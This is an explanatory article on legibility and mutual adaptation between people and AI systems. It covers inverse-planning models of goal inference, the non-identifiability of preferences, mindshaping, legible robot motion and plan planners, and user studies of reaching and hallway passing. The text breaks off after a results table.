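# Legibility and mutual adaptation between people and AI systems

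## What do legibility and mindshaping mean?

Behaviour is legible when an observer can infer the actor's true goal from it early and with confidence. Roboticists use the term "legibility" for movement, but it applies just as well to clicks, requests and any other behaviour from which one party has to guess another's goal. People and machines both change how they act to be more legible.

When a robot arm reaches for one of two cups standing side by side, the straight paths to the cups nearly coincide for most of their length, so a person across the table cannot tell which cup the robot will take until the gripper has almost arrived. If the arm swings wide to the left at the start, its path is longer, but the person can tell within moments that it will take the left cup. A person can also adapt to a machine. A listener hears a song she likes on a streaming app but skips it, because she has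 noticed that whenever she lets a song like it play to the end, the app queues fifty similar ones, which is more than she wants.

Both cases involve a small sacrifice (a shorter path, three minutes of a good song) to help observers understand a goal correctly. The sacrifice is needed because observers can't see goals and have to infer them, using assumptions about how goals produce behaviour.

### How an observer infers a goal

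Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, gave this inference a mathematical form. Planning runs from goal to action: an agent wants to be somewhere, looks at the lie of the land and works out a route. An observer runs the same reasoning backwards and asks which goal would have made this route a sensible one. The formula is Bayes' rule:

P(Goal | Actions, Environment) ∝ P(Actions | Goal, Environment) × P(Goal | Environment)

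The left side is how strongly the observer should believe in a goal after watching the agent. The first term on the right, the likelihood, is how probable the observed actions would be for an agent with that goal. The second, the prior, is how plausible the goal was before the agent moved. The observer multiplies the two for every candidate goal and rescales the results so they add up to one.

The likelihood contains most of the model's psychological assumptions. Baker and colleagues assume that an agent incurs a small penalty for each step until it reaches its goal, so it usually favours short routes. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where value is the negative of the expected total penalty. When β is high, the agent almost always takes the shortest path, and as β approaches zero, it wanders at random.

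A maze from their experiments illustrates the rule. Goal A is in the upper right corner and goal B is in the lower right. A wall with a gap in it stands between the agent and both goals, and the agent walks round the end of the wall. An agent bound for B would probably have gone through the gap, so the detour is evidence for A. As an illustration with invented numbers, if agents bound for A go round 80% of the time, agents bound for B go round 20% of the time, and both goals were equally plausible at first, then the probability of A after the detour is 0.8. If the gap were closed, the same detour would be almost no evidence of the agent's goal, because a movement is evidence only to the extent that the agent could have done something else, and now every agent would have to go round.

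Baker and colleagues showed 99 short animations of this kind to 16 people. They told participants that the animations showed aliens moving towards marked goals, and paused each one to ask how likely each goal was. In a second experiment, 16 participants saw a whole path and then judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. The researchers compared the ratings with three versions of inverse planning, which differ in the goals they allow, and with a rule of thumb that uses only the agent's latest step. The table gives the average correlation of each with people's judgements.

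| What the observer assumes | Judging during the movement | Judging in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| A goal that can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| A final goal, possibly with a stop before it | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Rule of thumb: the goal is whatever the last step pointed at | 0.96 | 0.91 |

A lead of 0.97 over 0.96 is small, even if it passed a significance test. Every method gives about the same answer for most of the animations, and the gap comes from the trials in which the latest steps fit A and B equally well and only the earlier route distinguishes them. In those trials, people who had seen the agent go round the wall rated A nearly twice as likely as B. Inverse planning predicts this but the rule of thumb does not, so people do seem to weigh the whole path when they need to. The experimenters also gave them a lot of help by telling them that the aliens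 were pursuing goals and marking the three candidates on the screen with letters.

### Why behaviour does not settle the goal

Outside the laboratory, nobody marks the possible goals for the observer. Baker and colleagues begin their paper with a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs back the way she came. She may have been heading for the same place all along but moving erratically. She may have changed her mind, or she may have posted a letter and be rushing to her next errand. Each explanation matches one of the three versions of inverse planning in the table, and her behaviour fits all three. This is an example of underdetermination, which means that the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals, beliefs and degrees of rationality.

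*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a theorem about how far the problem goes. It models a person as two parts, a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function represents what the person wants by assigning a number to every action in every situation. The planner covers everything between wanting and doing, including skill, biases and mistakes. It takes R as input and produces the policy π, the full rule for what the person does in each situation. An observer sees π and wants to recover R.

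Armstrong and Mindermann assume that this observer knows π perfectly, which no real observer does, so watching for longer would add nothing. Even then, the observer can't rule out any R, because for every R there is some planner that turns it into π. This is easy to prove, since a planner that ignores its input and always outputs π works for every R.

Three of the combinations matter most. Suppose a man takes tea whenever someone offers him tea or coffee.

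- He wants tea and picks what he wants. The reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- He wants to avoid tea and reliably picks the worst option open to him. The reward is the negative of the first one, and the planner picks the lowest.
- He wants nothing. The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner just outputs tea.

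All three yield identical actions in every situation, so no observation can distinguish them. The second case generalises to any planner p. If −p is the planner that handles a reward R the way p would handle −R, then −p with the reward −R does exactly what p does with R, since the two minus signs cancel. Every sensible interpretation of a person's behaviour therefore has an alternative that fits equally well but reverses all their goals.

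Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the second and third readings, silly as they seem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing. By this measure, the silly readings are very simple. Each needs little more than the policy itself plus a few lines of code, and the reversed twin of a sensible reading is only a minus sign or two longer than the original. A sensible reading has to record which of the person's choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. For example, a full account of someone's irrationality has to include facts such as that people will pay more or less for goods after looking at the last digits of their social security number, and that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

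Armstrong and Mindermann argue at length that sensible readings are longer, but they offer this only as a conjecture. Their results also hold only for programming languages in which basic operations have short expressions, because a language can be rigged to make anything short. The point about the reversed twin does not need the conjecture, and it is more damaging because it means that simplicity cannot be used to distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite.

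Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour already knew of milder ambiguities. For example, they can't tell whether every reward has been doubled, but this is harmless because doubling doesn't change any choice. Some other ambiguities disappear once an observer has seen a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. This one remains, and it means that a helper cannot guarantee a good result. Whatever policy the helper follows, there is a reward function consistent with the person's behaviour under which the loss is at least half the worst possible.

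Yet people constantly infer what others want, and they often agree about what a third person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. These assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative, cover which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One such assumption, built into the inverse-planning model, is that agents are efficient apart from random slips. It fails when the slips are systematic. If a smoker has sincerely resolved to quit but keeps lighting up, an observer who expects only random errors will infer that the smoker wants to smoke.

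### Mindshaping

Philosophers of mind have encountered the same difficulty. They usually explain why humans coordinate so well, even with strangers and on projects that last for years, by saying that humans are exceptionally good at mindreading, which means inferring another agent's mental states from what it does and says. Tadeusz Zawidzki (2026), in *What Is Mindshaping?*, objects that behaviour depends on whole networks of beliefs and desires. The same thing may frighten one person and leave another indifferent because they know different things about it. Any finite stretch of behaviour is therefore compatible with an infinite set of thoughts, and Zawidzki does not see how any of the standard theories of mindreading solves this problem.

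His alternative is mindshaping, in which people change their own and others' minds and behaviour so that they fit shared patterns and become easier to interpret. On this view, an interpreter can understand the people she meets largely because mindshaping has already made them similar to her. They grew up finding the same facts relevant and the same outcomes desirable as she does, so she can ignore nearly all of the thoughts that are logically consistent with their behaviour.

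Matteo Mameli (2001) used the word "mindshaping" earlier, in *Mindreading, Mindshaping, and Evolution*, for expectancy effects, in which attributing a mental state to someone helps to bring that state about. Bryce Huebner retells one of Mameli's examples in his review of Zawidzki's book *Mindshaping*. Adults expect young girls to have certain feelings and interests, so they keep the girls away from "boys' toys" and boyish games. The girls then have different experiences, come to see themselves differently, and end up behaving in ways that seem to confirm the adults' expectations. Mameli treats this kind of shaping as an effect of mindreading, but Zawidzki reverses the order. *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?* explains that mindshaping in Zawidzki's sense must act on the mind and not merely on behaviour, be independent of mindreading, and be what makes mindreading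 computationally feasible.

Zawidzki (2013), in *Mindshaping*, treats these capacities to shape one another's minds as the main difference between human social cognition and that of other animals. The main mechanisms are familiar ones:

- **Imitation.** Humans copy the details of how someone does a thing as well as its result, so that two people with the same aim tend to go about it in the same way.
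- **Teaching.** Adults pass on what to notice and what to care about along with the skill itself.
- **Norms.** People keep track of how one ought to act and correct those who stray. Many kinds of conformity are also rewarding in themselves, as Huebner notes, so people often comply when nobody is there to correct them.
- **Self-narrative.** People tell a story about who they are and what role they play, and then try to live up to it.

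These mechanisms change the tea-drinker's behavior without improving the observer's ability to interpret it. A community that teaches its members to take what they want when someone offers it, and disapproves of anyone who does otherwise, produces people whose choices are a fairly reliable guide to what they want. The theorem still holds, because even a perfectly uniform population would fit the reversed reading as well as any other. But the hypothesis suggests where the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann posit could come from, and why they serve people so well.

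Victoria McGeer, another philosopher, emphasizes regulation. She treats folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires, as a set of norms that people learn to satisfy, while most theorists treat it as a tool for prediction. *First-person Folk Psychology* (de Bruin, 2016) quotes her remark that we "habitually conform to norms that invest our actions with common meaning". On this view, people learn to understand others as children, by giving and asking for reasons in conversation rather than by watching from a distance. When someone breaks a norm, an explanation of what she believed and wanted makes the act intelligible again.

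People also regulate themselves. De Bruin's example is again the smoker who has decided to quit but finds the habit stronger. Going over the arguments once more will not help him much, but he can stay inside when his friends go out for a cigarette and ask them not to give him any. McGeer calls this self-regulative agency. On her account, saying "I have quit" both reports a state of mind and commits the speaker to arranging his life so that the sentence comes true. If he succeeds, other people can rely on what he says, and the observer who expects only random slips will no longer misjudge him.

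The listener who skips a song does something similar on a small scale. She regulates her behaviour to suit an interpreter, but the interpreter is software and no community taught her the rule. Some philosophers have asked whether mindshaping could also work on machines. Dorsch (2025), for example, considers a social robot that people train to keep its behaviour in line with changing norms and eventually to regulate itself by them.

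### Convention and shared understanding

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines legibility and predictability through inferences that run in opposite directions. A movement is legible if an observer can infer the goal from it, and predictable if it is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. The two can conflict, as they do with the cups. Someone who doesn't know the robot's goal learns little from a straight reach and a great deal from the wide swing, but someone who knows that the robot is going for the left cup expects the straight reach and finds the swing odd.

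Legibility also depends on who is watching. The swing helps only if the robot's observer model (its assumptions about how a watcher infers goals from behaviour) is roughly right about the person at the table. Similarly, the listener guesses that the app will take a skip to mean "less of this", but she may be wrong about how much less.

Suppose she is right often enough. Over some months she learns when to skip, the app's recommendation algorithm adjusts to how she skips, and she gets the variety she wanted. She and the app now have at least a convention, a regularity that each party follows because the other does, though a different one would have worked as well. Driving on the left is the usual example. A skip could just as well have meant "save this for later" if she and the app had both treated it that way.

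Shared understanding also requires agreement about goals or meanings that still holds in new situations, and philosophers dispute what else it requires. Suppose the listener asks the app for a playlist of her favourite songs for a long drive, and every song she ever skipped out of caution is missing. The app's user model, its internal estimate of what she likes, had always treated a skip as dislike. Daily use hadn't revealed the difference, because on an ordinary evening the app should play the same next song whether she dislikes the one she skipped or likes it but doesn't want to hear it fifty times.

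Engineers now build machines that adjust to people, and people adjust to the machines, often at the same time. Does this lead them to understand each other, or to settle into a convention that works in familiar situations and hides a difference in goals? If these outcomes look alike from day to day, how could we distinguish them?

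## How does a robot choose movements that reveal its goal?

To choose a movement that reveals its goal, a robot needs to predict what a person will conclude from each movement it could make. Dragan and colleagues used inverse planning to make this prediction. Before the robot moves, its planner works out what goal an observer would infer at every point along a candidate path, then adjusts the path so that the observer should identify the right goal sooner.

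### From expected cost to inferred goal

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the full derivation. It starts with a cost function C, which assigns a number to every path the robot could take. C represents what the observer expects the robot to economise on, such as the length of the path or how close it comes to obstacles. The observer expects cheap paths, but a slightly wasteful one wouldn't astonish her, so the probability of a path falls off exponentially with its cost. Among the paths that end at a goal G,

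P(path | G) ∝ exp(−C(path))

The most predictable path is the one with the highest probability on this formula, which is simply the cheapest path to G.

Halfway through a movement, the observer has seen only the piece from the start S to the current position Q. To find how probable that piece is if the goal is G, take all the paths from S to G, weight each by exp(−C), and ask what share of the total weight belongs to paths that begin with the observed piece. There are infinitely many such paths, so Dragan and Srinivasa use a standard shortcut called Laplace's method, which replaces the sum over all paths between two points with a constant times the weight of the cheapest one. If V_G(Q) is the cost of the cheapest path from Q to G, the constants cancel and Bayes' rule gives

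P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ exp(V_G(S) − C(S to Q) − V_G(Q)) × P(G)

The exponent measures how much of a detour the robot has made if it is going to G. The minimum total cost of the trip was V_G(S) at the start and is now C(S to Q) + V_G(Q), given the path the robot has already taken. The larger the increase, the less the observer believes that the robot is going to G.

The legibility score is a weighted average of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal G* over the whole movement:

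legibility(path) = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

Dragan and Srinivasa suggest the weight f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. This gives early moments the most weight and the last moment none, since anyone can see which cup the robot was reaching for once the gripper has closed on it.

*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) describes predictable motion as maximising P(path | goal) and legible motion as maximising P(goal | path). Bayes' rule connects the two, but P(goal | path) also depends on how well the path fits every other goal. A path can therefore be more legible even if it fits its own goal slightly worse, as long as it fits the other goals much worse.

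### A worked reach

Suppose a robot hand starts at (0, 0) and could be reaching for cup A at (−1, 4) or cup B at (1, 4). Its true goal is B. The observer considers both cups equally likely and expects the robot to prefer short paths, with a penalty of 5 times the path's length. One path runs straight to B and passes through (0.25, 1). The other first goes out to (0.75, 1), then straight to B.

At (0.25, 1) the hand has added nothing to the shortest possible trip to B but 0.158 to the shortest trip to A. The difference multiplied by 5 is 0.79, so the odds on B are exp(0.79), or about 2.2 to 1, which is a probability of 0.69. At (0.75, 1) the hand has added 0.137 to a trip to B but 0.600 to a trip to A, and the odds on B rise to about 10 to 1.

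| Position of the hand | Detour if the goal is B | Detour if the goal is A | P(B), cost 5 × length | P(B), cost 1 × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 1), on the straight path | 0 | 0.158 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| (0.75, 1), on the bent path | 0.137 | 0.600 | 0.91 | 0.61 |

The bent path is about 3% longer. To an observer who already knows that the goal is B, it is also about half as probable as the straight one, so it is more legible but less predictable. The legibility score also covers the rest of the movement. Averaging the probability of B at heights 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with weights of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, gives roughly 0.69 for the straight path and 0.77 for the bent one. These scores are closer together than the probabilities at height 1 because both paths start from the same uninformative point and make the goal obvious towards the end.

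The last column of the table repeats the calculation for an observer who expects the robot to be much less careful about length. The multiplier works like β in inverse planning. With a multiplier of 1, the same swing raises the probability of B only from 0.54 to 0.61. No movement could convince this observer, because the two detours can differ by at most 2, the distance between the cups. Even when the hand is touching B, the formula gives B a probability of only 0.88.

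A robot with the wrong observer model will therefore misjudge how far to swing. If its planner assumes a multiplier of 5 and the person's expectations correspond to 1, the planner computes a probability of 0.91 for B when the person is barely leaning towards B. If the planner's multiplier is too low, the robot will make large gestures at someone who has already understood.

The legible path also depends on the layout of the scene. Dragan and Srinivasa show that the path must bend more when the goals are closer together or the reach is shorter. If every distance in the example were half as long, the straight path would give B only about 0.60 at the same stage, because heading slightly the wrong way wastes less movement over short distances. In one of their simulations, the legible path passes closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, because the true goal is on that side.

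Sometimes the legible path and the predictable path are the same. This happens when there is only one plausible goal, or when the true goal is the middle one of three, since a swing to either side would suggest one of the outer goals. Engineers used to assume that the two properties generally go together, which is true when a scene has no ambiguity. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues make a robot check for ambiguity before it moves. They call a scene ambiguous if, along the efficient path, the true goal's probability doesn't exceed every other goal's by a set margin. Computing these probabilities constantly would be slow, so their robot instead checks whether another goal lies inside an ellipse drawn along the line to its own goal. If one does, the robot moves expressively. Otherwise, it takes the efficient path.

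### Testing the contrast on people

Dragan and colleagues tested whether real observers respond as the formulas predict. They made videos in which a simulated dot, a two-armed mobile robot called HERB, or a human reached for one of two objects standing close together. Each character made one reach that scored higher on predictability and one that scored higher on legibility. The researchers slowed the videos down, kept HERB's timing, elbow and finger movements the same in both reaches, and cropped out the human's head so that observers couldn't use gaze as a clue.

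They recruited 432 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and split them between two parts of the experiment. In the predictability part, participants knew the goal. They drew the path they expected, watched the video, and rated from 1 to 7 how well the movement matched. In the legibility part, other participants had to stop the video as soon as they knew which object the character was reaching for. A wrong guess scored 0, and a correct guess scored more the earlier it came.

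Legible reaches scored 6.75 on average and predictable reaches 5.73. Random guessing would have averaged 2.5, so people could infer the goal of a predictable reach quite well, and the bend in the legible reach gave them a modest advantage. People rated predictable reaches 0.8 points higher for matching their expectations. Both differences were statistically significant, but in each case the type of path accounted for only about 2% of the variation in people's answers. The effects may be small partly because the reaches did not differ much. HERB's two paths had legibility scores of 0.67 and 0.63.

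The legible reach helped least when the human character made it. Participants who saw this exaggerated reach usually guessed right, but they took longer to commit to an answer. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that people have such firm expectations about human movement that even a slight oddity makes them hesitate.

HERB caused a different problem. Its "predictable" reach was no closer to what participants expected than its legible one. (For the human, the paper claims the expected result but prints a p-value of 0.28, presumably a misprint for 0.028.) Many of the paths that people drew for HERB curved like the legible reach or consisted of two straight segments. The researchers then asked five people without technical training how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and each of them imagined a different path:

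- One thought the hand was so big that it would have to come in from the right to avoid knocking over the other object.
- One also expected an approach from the right, but because a robot would be more careful than a human.
- One thought HERB was too stiff to reach naturally and would move one joint at a time.
- One expected it to grasp the bottle from above.
- One thought it would push against the other object to steady itself.

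So the cost function that Dragan and colleagues had assumed was wrong for HERB, and no single replacement would have suited all five people. The whole derivation, including the legibility score, depends on C, yet HERB's legible reach still helped people guess its goal. This is probably because moving away from the wrong object is informative to observers with many different expectations, so a robot can bend its reach in the right direction even if it misjudges how much a particular observer will learn from the bend.

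### How far to exaggerate

The planner finds a legible path by gradient ascent. It starts with the predictable path, stored as a list of points, calculates which small shift of those points would raise the legibility score most, makes the shift and repeats. The exaggerated swing results from this optimisation, not from an instruction to exaggerate. Animators have long used exaggeration for the same purpose.

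Dragan and Srinivasa's *Generating Legible Motion* shows that in some cases this process never stops by itself. The paper measures a movement's inefficiency by adding up squared speed along it, and with two goals, every further push away from the wrong one raises the legibility score a little. The worked example behaves much the same way. If the hand swung out to (3, 1), the probability of B would reach 0.999, but the path would be 64% longer than the straight one. Someone watching would probably wonder whether the robot was broken.

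The formula cannot represent this reaction. The cost of the movement so far, C(S to Q), is the same whichever goal the robot has, so it cancels out when the observer compares A with B, and the result depends only on where the hand is now. A bizarre path is improbable for both goals, and the formula shows only that B is more probable than A. People can also conclude that the robot is malfunctioning or that its goal is neither cup.

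Dragan and Srinivasa therefore put a cap on the cost, so that the planner looks for the most legible path with C(path) below a fixed value. They call the permitted region a trust region, since it's where they trust the observer model. When the cap is binding, the planner in effect climbs

legibility(path) − λ × C(path)

where λ is the price of being unexpected.

To find a good cap, they tested seven paths for the simulated dot: the predictable path and the most legible paths under caps of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. They recruited 320 people, showed each person only one path, and kept 297 responses. The choice of path accounted for about 20% of the variation in scores, much more than in the earlier experiment. Legibility rose until the cap reached 40 and then levelled off. The researchers had expected it to fall again at the highest caps, but it didn't fall significantly.

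They suspected that their measure was at fault. People who watched the path with a cap of 320 had mostly guessed either at the beginning or at the end, so their scores showed little about the middle. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of a movement, then guessed the goal and said how confident they were. The path with a cap of 40 did better than both the predictable path and the path with a cap of 320. People who saw the path with a cap of 320 were also more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal.

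The figure of 40 applies to one simple scene and one way of measuring cost, so another robot would need its own cap. A cap also doesn't correct the observer model; it only keeps the robot away from paths where the model is badly wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa propose two ways to address the cost function itself. The robot could learn it from the observer, for example from her demonstrations of how she expects the arm to move, or people could get used to the robot until they expect what it does. Their early attempts to familiarise people with the robot helped somewhat, but less when it moved unnaturally.

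### Learning the observer model from data

*SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) takes the first approach and replaces the hand-written cost function with a neural network. The network receives a point in space and a possible goal, and outputs a number for how strongly passing through that point suggests that goal. Adding up the numbers along a path gives a score for each goal, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. In principle, the training data could come from the usual experiment, in which people watch a movement and guess the goal. If 70% of them pick the blue cube, the model should learn to give it a probability of 0.7.

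The network processes each goal separately and measures position relative to that goal, so it can handle a table with more cubes than it was trained on. Wallkötter and colleagues trained it on 100,000 simulated paths of a robot arm over tables with two, three, five or six cubes. On tables with four or eight cubes, its accuracy was between 89% and nearly 100%, depending on what it was trained to predict.

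However, the network had learned to predict the output of formulas. Its training labels came from four existing legibility measures, including the one by Dragan and colleagues, rather than from people's guesses. The results show that a network of this kind can represent any of the four formulas, so it could perhaps represent people's expectations as well, but they don't show what people expect of a robot like HERB. Wallkötter and colleagues wanted to find out how much data a human study would need. The network needed about 10,000 different paths to reach 80% accuracy, which is too many for people to label by hand, though a rival method needed ten times as many.

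More recent systems generate paths with diffusion models, which turn random noise into a path in many small steps. Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, add a setting that ranges from −1 for the most ambiguous path, through 0 for the predictable one, to 1 for the most legible. A robot could then move very legibly when working with someone and efficiently when speed matters more. But their observer model is cruder than the one from 2013, because it assigns a goal a higher probability based only on how close the arm is to it. They tested the system only in simulation and measured its legibility with formulas.

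It matters which of the many formulas for legibility match people's judgments. Each team had usually tested paths from its own planner, which makes the results hard to compare. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (2022) instead compares the formulas on paths that none of them had generated. According to *Through the Clutter* (2024), a comparison of ten approaches favoured one by Bodden and colleagues. Wallkötter and colleagues write that this planner maps each point of the path into a space where the robot's distance to each goal is easy to measure, then adds up the distance to the true goal over the whole movement.

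### What the observer can see

The calculations so far assume that the observer sees the scene from above. Suppose she is instead sitting far to the right of the table in the worked example, level with it and looking left. Cup B now hides cup A, and the hand's swing to the right is hard to see because it comes towards her, so she learns almost nothing about the goal from the bend. Wallkötter and colleagues explain that Nikolaidis and colleagues solved this by projecting the path and the goals onto the observer's field of view, as a camera would, and calculating legibility in the resulting picture. The robot then bends its path in a way she can see. The method also allows for objects that block her view.

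When a service robot brings something to a person, the person may be looking elsewhere. *Legibot* (2024) therefore counts only the parts of the path within the person's field of view in its legibility score, and adds a penalty that encourages the robot to stay where the person can see it.

Walls can also hide a robot for most of its route. In a simulated maze in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025), the observer sees only a few cells, and the robot tries to signal that its goal is on the left. It goes to the leftmost visible cell and returns there several times before going to the goal. Each appearance raises the probability that the modeled observer assigns to the left goal. So does each disappearance, because the observer knows which cells the robot could have moved to while staying in view. A human observer might well find this pacing strange. The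 plan has the same defect as the hand that veers off to (3, 1), since the model of the observer covers only which goal the robot has, not whether something is wrong with it.

Legible motion can also reveal a robot's guess about a person's goal. When a person steers a robot arm with help from software, the software estimates her goal. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) adapts legible motion so that the arm shows her which goal the system has inferred and how confident it is, which gives her a chance to correct it.

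### Legible plans

A robot may need many separate actions to reach its goal, as when it sorts crates or prepares a meal. Legibility then depends on which actions it chooses and their order. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, distinguish goal legibility, which concerns what the robot is trying to achieve, from plan legibility, which concerns how it is trying to achieve it. A more legible plan need not be less efficient. For example, two ways of loading a ship may take equally long, but an observer with poor sensors may be able to tell which crate went aboard from only one of them.

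Planning software for such tasks usually works from a description in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which lists the starting conditions, the goal, and what each action requires and changes. The planner searches for the most efficient sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Ramírez and Geffner showed in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* that the same software can be used in reverse, to estimate how probable each goal is from the actions an agent has taken.

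Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, use a version of this idea to choose legible plans. For each possible goal, they run the planner twice, once freely and once with the requirement that the plan contain the observed actions. They then calculate

R = cost of the cheapest plan ÷ cost of the cheapest plan that contains the observed actions

Suppose a kitchen robot grinds coffee beans. The shortest plan for making coffee includes this step, so R is 1 for coffee. The shortest plan for making tea takes eight steps, or nine if the robot has to grind beans along the way, so R is 8/9, or about 0.89, for tea. The probability of the actions given a goal rises exponentially with R, so coffee is the better guess. R again measures the detour, but as a ratio, so counting each action as two steps would not change the observer's conclusions, whereas the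 same doubling would change them in the reaching example.

To find a legible plan, the software generates up to 200 different plans for the true goal and picks the one with the highest score. It scores each plan by working out what the observer would believe after each step, averaging how close those beliefs are to certainty about the true goal, and subtracting a penalty for the plan's length.

Persiani and Hellström stress that the robot must base this calculation on what the observer believes about the robot's situation, which may be wrong. Their example is a scout robot searching a building full of toxic gas while a commander follows its position on a map. The robot has detected obstacles that the map doesn't show. If it took the most efficient route, which goes round them, the commander would see it turn towards other rooms for no apparent reason and might mistake its destination. The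 legible plan takes the robot over some of the obstacles, which is less efficient, but on the commander's map that route leads clearly to the right room.

They tested the method on nine standard planning domains, with ten problems in each and four possible goals per problem. The table shows five of the domains, for an observer who sees every action. Each figure is a ratio to the shortest plan, so 2 means twice as legible or twice as long.

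| Domain | Legibility, no penalty | Length, no penalty | Legibility, small penalty | Length, small penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Stacking blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Moving on a grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the campus domain, a plan 10% longer is about 30% more legible. For intrusion detection, the software found no plan better than the shortest one. Without a penalty, block-stacking plans grew to six times their normal length, because the robot can raise its score by repeating loops of actions. A heavier penalty than the one in the table stops this but removes nearly all the gain in legibility, leaving an average gain of about 1% across the nine domains.

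The outcome also depends on how much the observer misses. When Persiani and Hellström removed 80% of the actions and their details from the observer's view, the gain in logistics without a penalty fell from 3.08 to 1.15, while in intrusion detection it rose from 1.00 to 1.16. They suspect that partial information does less harm in domains where certain actions serve only one goal, but conclude that the effect is hard to predict. All the observers in these tests were simulated, and Persiani and Hellström leave to future work whether people would find the same plans legible.

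## Does readable movement help the people around a robot?

Someone watching a video of a robot only has to guess its goal, but someone working beside the robot also has to act on that guess. Guessing earlier helps her only if she then acts earlier, and she might wait anyway to be sure. She might also need to know something other than the goal, such as whether the robot is about to get in her way.

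### Filling tea orders

Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), had 18 people fill tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups while the participant collected ingredients from bins of the same colour, so participants couldn't start until they knew which cup the robot was reaching for. Each participant worked with three versions of the robot. One took an efficient, predictable path, one took an exaggerated, legible path, and one took a path from a standard planner that only avoids collisions. The planner's paths vary from run to run, and the researchers deliberately picked ones that were hard to read. The main test was the third of four orders, when the cups stood close together.

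The researchers timed how long participants took, from the robot's first movement, to name the right cup or reach for the right ingredients. Participants took 33% less time with the legible path than with the predictable one, and 17 of the 18 were quicker. On the first order, when the cups stood further apart, the two paths did equally well. Fifteen participants also finished the whole order faster, but the average difference wasn't significant (p = 0.27). This may be because some participants who had identified the cup early looked back at the robot to check, as seen in the video recordings, and lost part of the time they had gained. Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible version to the other two.

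In the questionnaires, participants tended to rate the legible path as more predictable than the efficient one, even though a legible path is by definition the less expected of the two. Some called it "direct" or "efficient", and some remembered the efficient path as heading for the wrong cup first. The researchers then showed videos of both reaches to 16 people online, who did not have to make tea and only chose the reach that better matched their expectations. They chose the efficient path about 70% of the time. People who need to coordinate with a robot apparently come to believe that they expected whichever movement made their job easier, so their ratings are a poor guide to what they understood at the time.

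### Meeting a robot in a hallway

The robot in the tea task followed a path planned in advance, and only the participant had to adapt. In a corridor, both walkers respond to each other. The museum guide robots RHINO and MINERVA, which worked among visitors in Bonn and Washington in the late 1990s, treated people as obstacles that would not react. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) describes what often goes wrong with such robots. The robot fails to predict a person's next step and surprises her with its own movement. She then reacts unpredictably, and the two sway from side to side in what roboticists call the "reciprocal dance".

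Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, tested which signals help people get past a robot. They built a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long in their laboratory and recruited 45 people from a university. Participants walked between easels at either end, putting coloured stickers on each, while a slim wheeled robot drove towards them head-on. Each person completed five trials of about 80 seconds, and a different strategy controlled the robot in each.

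All five strategies run on the same control software. Twenty times a second, it scores 250 possible movements for the next three seconds on progress and safety. One strategy has no legibility term. The other four also reward movements that reveal the robot's intent, but they differ in what they count as its intent.

Goal-based legibility signals which end of the hallway the robot is heading for, much as the reaching robots signalled which cup they were reaching for. Passing-side legibility signals whether the robot will pass on the left or the right by steering it towards a point to one side of the hallway's end. The software picks the side at random and keeps to it for the whole encounter. In the dynamic version, the robot estimates from the person's path which side she is likely to take, signals the other side, and can change its choice as she moves.

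The last strategy, Social Momentum, does not use these artificial target points. When two walkers pass, the line between them rotates clockwise or anticlockwise, depending on which side they pass on. The software calculates this rotation as angular momentum. Its sign gives the side, and its size shows how clearly the pair have settled on that side. The software then favours movements that strengthen the rotation that has already begun.

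To measure how early an encounter was settled, Goyal and colleagues calculated at each moment how close the person and the robot would come if both kept their current speed and direction. They counted the encounter as settled once this predicted distance rose to 0.8 metres and stayed there. The table shows how long before the closest approach this happened, the robot's share of the manoeuvring that prevented a collision, and participants' ratings of the robot's competence on a nine-point scale.

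| Strategy | Conflict resolved before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoidance | Rated competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 1.63 s | 0.23 | 5.75 |
| Dynamic passing side | 1.16 s | 0.19 | 5.66 |
| Fixed passing side | 1.22 s | 0.18 | 5.05 |
| No legibility term | 0.28 s | 0.14 | 5.05 |
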